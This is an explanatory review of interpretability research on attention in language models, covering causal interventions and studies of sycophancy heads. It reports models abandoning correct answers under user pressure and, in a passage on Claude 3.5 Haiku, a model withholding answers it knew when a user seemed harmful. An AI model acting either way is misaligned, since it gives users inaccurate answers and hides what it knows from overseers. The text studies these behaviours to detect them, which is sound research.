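Two small comparisons in language models fit this conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. Both studies averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed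 a single head that influenced the behaviour.

Models can also be trained to have misleading attention weights. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them. Jain and Wiegreffe note that this worked for BERT, which has many heads and layers. In research on hidden behaviour, low attention to a suspicious word therefore does not rule out its influence.

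A standard transformer depends on attention to carry information between words, whereas a BiLSTM can do this without it, so the finding that some models hardly need attention does not extend to transformers. Bastings and Filippova report that equal attention weights considerably damage translation models, although random weights have little effect on text classifiers. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) cite a study in which attention in single-text classifiers worked much like a simple gate, but they caution that this does not apply to self-attention in transformers.

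The correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 need to be measured again, and it isn't obvious which attention patterns to use. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 40 layers of 40 heads produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens. To compare attention with another measure of importance, researchers have to select some of these patterns or combine them into one score per word, so a low correlation might reflect that choice.

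Researchers also need new evidence on how far attention weights can change without affecting a language model's output. It is easy to change the weights while keeping one score fixed, but much harder while keeping the probabilities of 100,000 tokens nearly fixed. The earlier identifiability result guarantees that a head's weights can vary in long texts, but not that they can vary much. Counting changed predictions is also hard to apply to language modelling, where Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might change which word is ranked first.

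Jain and Wiegreffe no longer consider attention very useful for explaining single predictions, but they still think it is important for understanding how transformers work. For example, a head might reliably copy names even if its weights are little help in explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, because no simplified account of a model will be right in every case. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

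*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an explanation's importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when researchers intervene in the model. The interventions must create conditions that training prepared the model to handle. Jain and Wallace's changes to attention weights after training would probably fail this second requirement, and Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection in 2019. An attention heat map would not meet the definition until someone had tested its predictions by intervening in the model.

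## How interventions test what attention causes

If researchers change only the attention to a word, or only what a head copied from it, and the model's answer changes, the part they changed had a causal effect. A causal explanation of a behaviour identifies which parts of the model produce it, and so implies what would happen if those parts worked differently, which researchers can't infer from an attention pattern alone.

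### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses some requests but complies when a user uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its refusals.

| Level | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it does not support |
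|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | Researchers can predict refusals from these activations | The model computes its refusals there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

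An attention trace is evidence of association. Suppose a head attends strongly to the word "poison" whenever a model refuses. The head might cause the refusals, or an earlier layer might detect a dangerous request and separately cause both the refusal and the attention. Both explanations would produce the same traces, so collecting more won't show which is right. Researchers can test them by removing the head. The refusals should stop if the head causes them and continue if the earlier layer causes them separately.

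Joshi and colleagues think researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. If removing a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) changes a behaviour, this shows that the particular removal had an effect on the tested prompts. Other components may matter just as much.

They also consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify. Anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and see the effect of that exact change. But it is difficult to know which change to the activations corresponds to a question like "What if the model had not recognised the request as harmful?"

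### Ablation, patching and knockout

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the causal effect of an internal value o as

ΔF = F(o ← õ) − F(o)

F is a number that describes the output, such as the score of one token, and õ is the value that replaces o. The methods differ mainly in what they replace and with what.

**Ablation** replaces a component's output with zero or with its average. If the score of "brother" is 6 in the normal run and 4.5 when a head is ablated, the effect is −1.5. This measures how much the output depends on the head, including any changes the ablation causes in the rest of the model.

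**Activation patching** copies a value from a run on a different prompt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, say with D, until the user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied values from the plain run into the run with the opinion and checked how far the model returned to D. Let Δ be the score of D minus the score of B. The measure is

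(Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ with the opinion)

If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the result is 3/6, or 0.5, so the copied value restored half the difference. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, while this kind of patching tests whether one component is enough to restore the original answer.

**Attention knockout** stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions. Like the causal mask, it acts on the scores before the softmax. In the worked example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, blocking "Anna" leaves scores of 1 and 0 for "thanked" and "her". Their weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the head's mixture changes from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.27, 1.00).

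The knockout removed what the head copied from "Anna", but it also tripled the weight on "thanked". Researchers can avoid this by setting the weight on "Anna" to zero after the softmax. The mixture is then (0.09, 0.33), but the weights add up to only 0.33, which never happens in an ordinary head. Both kinds of knockout measure how much the output depends on the direct route between the chosen positions, whether researchers block a single word or a whole sentence of a reasoning trace. To learn why the head attended to those positions, they would have to change the inputs to its scores.

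### All three methods on one model

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies all three methods to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model scores it at a marker token placed in front of it. When Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned usually followed the name. They wanted to know where in the network the name affected the choice.

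The researchers selected layers and heads using two types of question and tested them on two other types. The middle column of the table covers the 160 questions of the types used for testing, and the last column covers all 320.

| Intervention | Followed the misplaced name | Correct with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Block attention from markers to names, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
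| Block attention from markers to descriptions, same layers | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Block attention from markers to the question, same layers | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Ablate the 10 most influential heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Ablate the 80 most influential heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |

The third and fourth interventions are controls. If any knockout in layers 14 to 17 had reduced the name's influence, the first result would have shown only that those layers are fragile. The last column shows that ablating 80 heads ruined the model's ordinary performance, so its apparent effectiveness is misleading.

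Patching pointed to the same layers. When Khan and colleagues restored the original values at the name tokens after layer 15, they recovered 90% of the correct option's lost lead. After layer 20 they recovered only 17%, because the information had already moved to the markers. Restoring the markers instead had almost no effect before layer 13 and recovered 90% after layer 16. (These figures are for the question types used for selection.)

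They also compared attention with causal effect. Across groups of four layers, knockouts tended to have more effect where the markers attended more to the names, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The 13 groups overlap, so this is only suggestive. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the names and the effect of ablation was 0.01. A researcher could therefore have used an attention trace to find roughly the right layers, but not to choose a head.

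Khan and colleagues trained two other versions of the model on questions with altered names, and these followed a misplaced name only 11% and 16% of the time. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, the rates rose to between 56% and 58%. Training had left the route from the names in place but made the descriptions outweigh it. Anyone who tested these versions only by asking questions could have concluded that the shortcut was nearly gone.

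Laya is an encoder whose positions can attend in both directions, and the questions were synthetic, so the layer numbers do not carry over to chat models. The study also shows why guesses need testing, since 9 of the 12 predictions that the researchers wrote down beforehand and could score failed, including their guess that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers.

### Whether attention can be changed in isolation

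*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) argues that experiments on attention cannot produce causal explanations. It relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which requires interventions to be "surgical". To show that A causes C, a researcher has to change A while holding fixed any other variable that could affect C.

Grimsley and colleagues argue that the experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith fail this test. The attention layer receives its input from a long series of earlier calculations, so the relevant variables include those calculations as well as the weights. Since nobody can control all the variables in such a large, interdependent system, they conclude that attention weights cannot causally explain what a neural model does. They advise researchers to look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical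 ones.

In practice, this objection is weak when researchers have the whole model. The earlier layers have finished by the time a head computes its attention weights, so changing the weights cannot affect those layers at that position. Other heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they do not change either. Later heads might change, but researchers can prevent this by saving those heads' outputs from the normal run and making the model use them.

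Grimsley and colleagues also give an example in which a cause affects its outcome only through other variables. They regard a surgical intervention as impossible there, because holding those variables fixed would prevent any effect. But measuring the total effect doesn't require holding them fixed, since the cause produces its effect through them.

Two problems remain. Attention weights add up to 1, so changing one also changes others, as the knockout of "Anna" showed, and no experiment can test one weight alone. The new weights may also be a combination that the trained model would never compute, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the altered heat maps. The effect is still real, but it may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grimsley and colleagues' narrower conclusion, that attention weights alone are not a causal explanation, is better supported.

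### Heads that attend to the same name with opposite effects

A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, illustrates why attention weights alone are not enough to show what attention causes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and others, describes the circuit using sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna", the indirect object. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites this work as an example of using ablation to isolate a small set of heads responsible for a task.

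At the end of the sentence, some heads that attend to the correct name promote it and others suppress it. Suppose two heads have identical attention patterns at this position, each giving "Anna" a weight of 0.8. The first copies information that raises the score of "Anna" by 3, and the second copies information that lowers it by 1. If no later component responds, removing the first head lowers the score by 3 and removing the second raises it by 1.

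The two heads differ in their output-value circuits. Researchers need a signed measure to detect this difference, because a measure of only how much the output changed would class both heads as important without distinguishing them.

Indirect objects suit this kind of work because each sentence has one right name and one wrong name, so the difference between their scores is an obvious choice for F. The choice is much less obvious for a behaviour such as a misleading answer several paragraphs long.

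### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. They had measured how attention falls with distance in several small models. On average, a token 80 positions back received 82% to 92% less attention than one five positions back. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation might help pass information along, and tested whether more attention to these tokens would improve predictions.

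The intervention added the same constant, δ, to every attention score for a function word before the softmax, in all layers and heads. With δ set to 2, attention to function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Repetitions with different random samples | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | None detected |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None detected |
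| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at long ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation rather than driving it. The results count against the simple idea that a model makes better use of a word when it attends to that word more. But the evidence of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from only two repetitions, and the largest drop came with δ at 0.1, which multiplies a function word's share relative to other words by just 1.1. A drop that large from so small a change may well be noise.

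The null results are also less clear than they look. A δ of 2 multiplies the attention to function words, relative to other tokens, by e², or about 7.4. A head that gave function words 20% of its attention would then give them 65%, more than three times as much. A head that already gave them 80% would give them 97%, a relative rise of 21%. The average increase that Dangal and Shakya measured is close to the second case, so much of that attention may have come from heads with little room to change. They also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that the bias might not have worked at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

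Another of their arguments seems mistaken. In a fact-recall test at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B beat all the distractors in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. They say the gap between OPT and LLaMA is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. But attention fell least in OPT and most in GPT-2, so all three models are in the predicted order. With only three models, which differ in design and size, this is weak evidence for either side.

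In GPT-2, adding a comma at a likely clause boundary lowered the probability of the target word 80 tokens later by only 0.007, compared with 0.029 for adding random words at random places. Dangal and Shakya suggest that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. They point out that part of the difference could come from where they put the commas.

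Even without these problems, applying the same bias to all heads could not show whether a particular head's attention matters. It strengthens useful and harmful heads together, and their effects may cancel out. Khan and colleagues changed specific connections in four layers, and the model's choices changed by more than 50 percentage points.

### Sycophancy: attention and ablation pick out different heads

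Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied it in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. (This is not the Jain from the dispute over heat maps.) They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to respond as a warm person, a flatterer, someone who avoids conflict, or a neutral person. For 96 heads in six layers, they compared the effect of ablation with six simpler measures, including how widely a head spread its attention and how much of that attention went to the persona description.

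Head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention more than any other head when the persona was sycophantic, yet removing it barely affected the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that its shift in attention resulted from the model's sycophantic state and was not a cause. Two heads in layer 30, which they had expected to matter for the flattering and conflict-avoiding personas, also had almost no effect.

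None of the six measures marked head 7 in layer 30 as unusual, but it stood out under ablation as the head most specific to sycophancy. This finding is less secure because it depends on a ratio. Jain and colleagues divided the effect of replacing the head's output with zero by the effect of replacing it with an average, and got 13 to 23. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head carries information the average cannot replace. But a poor replacement would disrupt the output and make the ratio low, so a high ratio seems to mean that the average does nearly as well as the real output.

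In a separate comparison, setting this head's output to zero disrupted the warm persona 2.34 times as much as it did the other two personas on average, which suggests the head plays some role. But the effects of individual heads were small. Removing the ten most important heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) studies cases where a model answers correctly, the user writes something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. The study started with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a behaviour from a model's activations. In Gemma-3-4B, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's doubt, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their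 attention more evenly.

They then intervened by adding a vector to a component's output to push it away from the sycophantic pattern.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama-3.2-3B: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Vector from the probes, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random vector, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Vector from the probes, feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |

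In Gemma, the feed-forward probes predicted sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy, but intervening on those layers did not reduce it. This is the gap between association and intervention that Joshi and colleagues describe. The random vector is a useful control because it accounts for a third of the improvement in Llama.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that their method works by reducing attention to the user's disagreement, but their experiment doesn't test this. They changed the heads' outputs after those heads had computed their attention weights, so any reduction in attention would have to happen in later layers or at later tokens. Blocking attention to the sentence expressing doubt would test their explanation more directly. They describe the attention patterns as "diagnostic correlation".

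Chen and colleagues have stronger causal evidence because they included a run in which the answer changed without any user opinion. They swapped the letters of two options, which moved the correct answer from D to B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the final position began to restore the original answer at around layer 12 when the opinion had changed it, but only at layer 17 when the swapped letters had changed it.

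The early heads that mattered only in the opinion run therefore probably carry the opinion. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on prompts without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

### When removing a head changes nothing

If a model can do without a head, ablating that head will show no effect even when it normally contributes to the output. Suppose two heads can each find the name "Anna" and pass it to a later layer, which adds 4 to the name's score whether it receives one copy or two. Ablating either head alone then leaves the score unchanged.

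The two heads might both copy the name every time, or the second might be a backup in a later layer that copies the name only if the first has not.

| Intervention | Both heads copy the name: added score | Head 2 is a backup: added score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Remove head 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove head 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove head 1 and hold head 2 at its normal output | 4 | 0 |

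Removing either head alone has an effect of zero, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both has an effect of 4 but does not distinguish the two arrangements. The intervention in the last row does, because it prevents the backup from responding. In the second arrangement, head 1 supplied the name in the normal run, although the answer would have been the same without it.

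Patching can also reveal such heads. If a researcher copies head 1's output from the original run into a run where neither head finds the name, the score rises by 4 in both arrangements. So a head can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary for it.

Searching for pairs of interchangeable heads by brute force would take a long time. Zhang and colleagues note that each intervention normally requires its own run of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 523,776 pairs. Testing every pair would still miss a group of three interchangeable heads, because disabling any two would leave the third working.

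Jain and colleagues removed some pairs of heads together, but their labels "synergistic" and "redundant" need careful reading. They measured effects by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They called one pair in layer 22 synergistic because its joint effect (0.032) was larger than the sum of the separate effects (0.018). They called another pair in the same layer redundant because its joint effect (0.004) was smaller than the sum (0.019). By this rule, the interchangeable heads in the two-head example would count as synergistic, because their joint effect is 4 and the sum of their separate effects is 0.

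Removing both heads in the "redundant" pair disrupted the model less than removing one of them alone, since the separate effects add up to 0.019 and at least one must therefore be 0.0095 or more. That would happen if the heads push the output in opposite directions. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two independent heads that push equally in the same direction would have a joint effect of (1 + 1)², or 4, while their separate effects would add up to 2. A joint effect somewhat above the sum therefore doesn't prove that two heads cooperate.

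### The choice of replacement value

Ablation replaces a component's output, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a researcher wants to know a head's effect on a prompt that contains a name. The head adds 4 to a score when the prompt contains a name and 3 when it does not, and half of the prompts contain a name.

| Replacement | Contribution after replacement | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
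| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Average over all prompts | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from a prompt without a name | 3 | −1 |

All three results are correct, but each measures a different effect. Setting the head's output to zero removes everything it adds, including the 3 that has nothing to do with names. The last replacement isolates the effect of having a name in the prompt, usually what researchers want to know. Contributions from attention sinks can act like the constant 3, so setting a head to zero may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. The head in this example would also get a ratio of 8 (4 divided by 0.5) on the measure that Jain and colleagues used, although most of what it adds is the same on every prompt.

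The choice between averages and zeros does not always matter. When Khan and colleagues removed the ten heads they found most influential, Laya followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of cases with averages and 65.0% with zeros.

A replacement can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a head outputs (1, 0) for "Anna" and (0, 1) for "Tom", its average output is (0.5, 0.5), which it may never produce for any real sentence. If it never does, later layers were not trained to respond sensibly to that value. Patching uses a value that the model computed, but inserts it into a different run, and that combination may also never occur in normal use.

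Sometimes the damage is obvious. When Genadi and colleagues changed several feed-forward layers at once, the model could produce text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". A fall in sycophancy would mean little there, because the model could no longer form proper sentences. Less severe damage is harder to notice, so researchers also measure performance on unrelated questions and repeat the intervention with random heads or vectors. Laya was 85.2% accurate with the original names after 80 random heads were removed, about twice its accuracy after the 80 most influential heads were removed. The influential heads must therefore do something important besides reading names.

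### Results that depend on the prompts

Chen and colleagues checked whether the heads that carried a user's opinion were also influential for other kinds of prompt. They compared the ten most influential early heads in each case and measured the correlation between all the early heads' effects.

| Kind of prompt | Shared with the original top ten | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without multiple-choice options | 8 | 0.85 |
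| Opinion stated after the model's first answer | 8 | 0.73 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 8 | 0.86 |
| "Are you sure?", with no answer proposed | 4 | 0.27 |

The first three results are good evidence that these heads respond to the opinion and not just to a letter or a repeated word. The model's response to "Are you sure?" relies largely on different heads. Several of these contained information about the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress that answer, much as some heads in GPT-2 suppress the correct name. Someone who had tested only stated opinions could have removed the first set of heads and wrongly concluded that the model would now stand by its answers.

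The selection of questions also limits these findings. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly after reading it. This is a sensible way to study how sycophancy happens, but it doesn't show what the same heads do when the model resists the opinion. The problem is greater for behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. An intervention on ordinary prompts can show no effect simply because the behaviour never started.

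## Why a head attends where it does

An intervention can show that a model's answer depends on a head's attention to a particular word, but not why the head attended to it. Suppose a model refuses a request because one head attends to "poison". The head might respond to the word itself, or to a sign of harmful intent that an earlier layer added at that position. The model might also refuse to explain how to protect a dog from rat poison in the first case, but probably not in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out which information in the query matched which information in the key.

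### Features and attribution graphs

A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, whose individual entries are seldom interpretable on their own. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognisable property, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle.

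Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how to find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the model's activations. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, often 32 times as long, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f prevents negative entries in z. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild h accurately while leaving most of z at zero, so each vector becomes a sum of relatively few features. Each entry of z is the strength, or activation, of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. To label a feature, researchers or a language model read the texts in which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

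An attribution graph connects the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and each connection shows how strongly one of these directly affects another. The graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Hanna and colleagues made a graph for Google's Gemma-2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". They suppressed these and strongly activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

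To calculate the connections exactly, the software holds the attention weights at their values from the original run, much as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The effect of one feature on another is then a linear calculation. However, because the graph treats the weights as given, it can't show what produced them.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The main connection in the attribution graph runs from the first "Sally" to the output, so the graph explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found such graphs useless for many prompts because they didn't explain the important step, which was how the model chose where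 to attend.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Their solution starts from the attention score before the softmax. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the reading position, x_k is the residual stream at the read position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose x_q is a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and x_k is a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ. Multiplying out the two sums gives

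score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

The score is now a sum of contributions, one from each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The part in brackets depends on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. A pair raises the score if this part is positive and lowers it if negative.

In the first worked example, the head at "her" gave "Anna" a score of 2. Suppose each position has two active features, and the bracketed values for the four pairs are 1.5, 0.25, 1 and −0.5.

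| | "Anna" is a name (activation 1) | "Anna" is the first word (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "her" is a pronoun (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| The text is about family (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1 |

The four contributions add up to 4, and dividing by √4 gives the score of 2. The largest contribution comes from pairing the "pronoun" feature in the query with the "name" feature in the key. We can also use the table to predict the result of an intervention. Removing the "name" feature from the key at "Anna" removes the contributions of 3 and 1, which leaves a score of 0. Since "thanked" and "her" still have scores of 1 and 0, the attention weight on "Anna" falls from 0.67 to 0.21.

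In a real model, each vector also includes a constant part, called the bias, and an error, the part the autoencoder could not rebuild. With 100 active features on each side, each vector would have 102 parts, giving 102² = 10,404 terms. The software sorts the terms by size, and researchers read the largest. The terms add up to the exact score, but researchers can't interpret a large term that involves an error.

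Many models also rotate their queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so the score reflects distances between tokens that the residual stream does not contain. Kamath and colleagues write that the method can be extended to such models. They left the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" prompt for later work, although position probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

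### Giving each head credit for a connection

A model has many heads, so researchers first need to know which ones carried a connection in the graph. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each head. If a feature with activation aₛ and direction vₛ affects a later feature with activation aₜ and direction vₜ, the head's loading is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Wₒ Wᵥ vₛ) × attention weight

The part in brackets measures how well the output-value circuit turns the first feature into the second. If that part is small, the head gets little credit even when its attention weight is large.

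This calculation works only if the connection crosses a single layer. With five attention layers of 32 heads each, information can pass through one head or none in each layer, so there are 33⁵ (about 39 million) possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in neighbouring layers. However, effects through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from.

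### Why Claude repeated "Sally"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combined two rough rules, attending to any name and attending to the names of aunts or uncles. To test the second rule, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used it to compute attention, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

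The word "Sally" by itself does not indicate an aunt, so the model must have added that information earlier. Kamath and colleagues traced it to earlier heads, which attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matched one for titles that precede a name. These heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, and the later heads matched on that mark.

A head can also attend to the same word for several reasons. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model had to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One match was between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", and another was between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, contributed little, so the two reasons were separate.

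### Multiple-choice answers

Kamath and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that selected "B" responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option. These heads always tended to attend to correct answers, and the tendency became stronger when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. The model's answer changed when Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature at B and added it at A or C, which they regard as support for their account.

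The trace only partly explained how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The feature drew on other features representing 1945 as the end of the war and on features in the question, but error nodes hid the rest of the path.

*Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how Anthropic later used the same approach on a model that was withholding answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. That is close to guessing, so the answers alone do not show whether the model had become confused or was holding back what it knew.

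The query-key circuits provided evidence that the model was withholding correct answers. Refusal features on the query side interacted with harm features on the key side, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which would hardly be possible if the model could no longer identify the correct answers. Anthropic presents these findings as preliminary.

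### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, two sets of heads checked whether the colour fitted the fruit. One set, called concordance heads, attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched. The other set, called discordance heads, did so when they clashed. Pairing yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana had the opposite effect. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

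Kamath and colleagues left the word "yellow" in the question but weakened one feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the input to the heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because changing the proposed reason for the attention changed both the attention and the answer.

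Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model answers "Yes" only when several concordance heads signal a match, while one clear mismatch may be enough to produce a "No".

### Where the explanations fall short

The decomposition explains a score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the score of "thanked" in the worked example rose from 1 to 3, the weight on "Anna" would drop from 0.67 to 0.26, even though every number in the feature table would stay the same. Researchers can decompose the scores of those positions too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which positions mattered.

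The interventions also had to cover many heads. For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues changed roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They had to change fewer than half as many when they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, so they suspect that backup heads start attending when others stop.

A larger problem is that an explanation from one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined where the head that selected multiple-choice answers attended in ordinary text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that the head finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to write, such as the next speaker in a dialogue.

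Another head did three unrelated things. It linked the parts of long words, linked each line break to an earlier one, and connected the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that it connected the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The decomposition had correctly explained the examples but had not shown where the rule stopped applying.

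Features sometimes explain attention that looks like nonsense. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave the word "a" an attention weight of 0.87 from the position of "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The largest feature pair matched Ivory Coast with Zambia, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This fits a pattern they had found in other sentences, where the head attends to things that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed five cities and a country, it attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

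Luger and colleagues write that no method yet splits attention layers into simple units as well as transcoders split feed-forward layers. Anthropic has since moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

### Tools for open-weight models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, and Anthropic's own researchers carried out these studies. A developer can study its own model's internals without releasing the weights, but outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude or try them on new prompts. Anthropic has published the HeadVis display software and a demonstration covering every head in the open-weight Gemma 3 1B.

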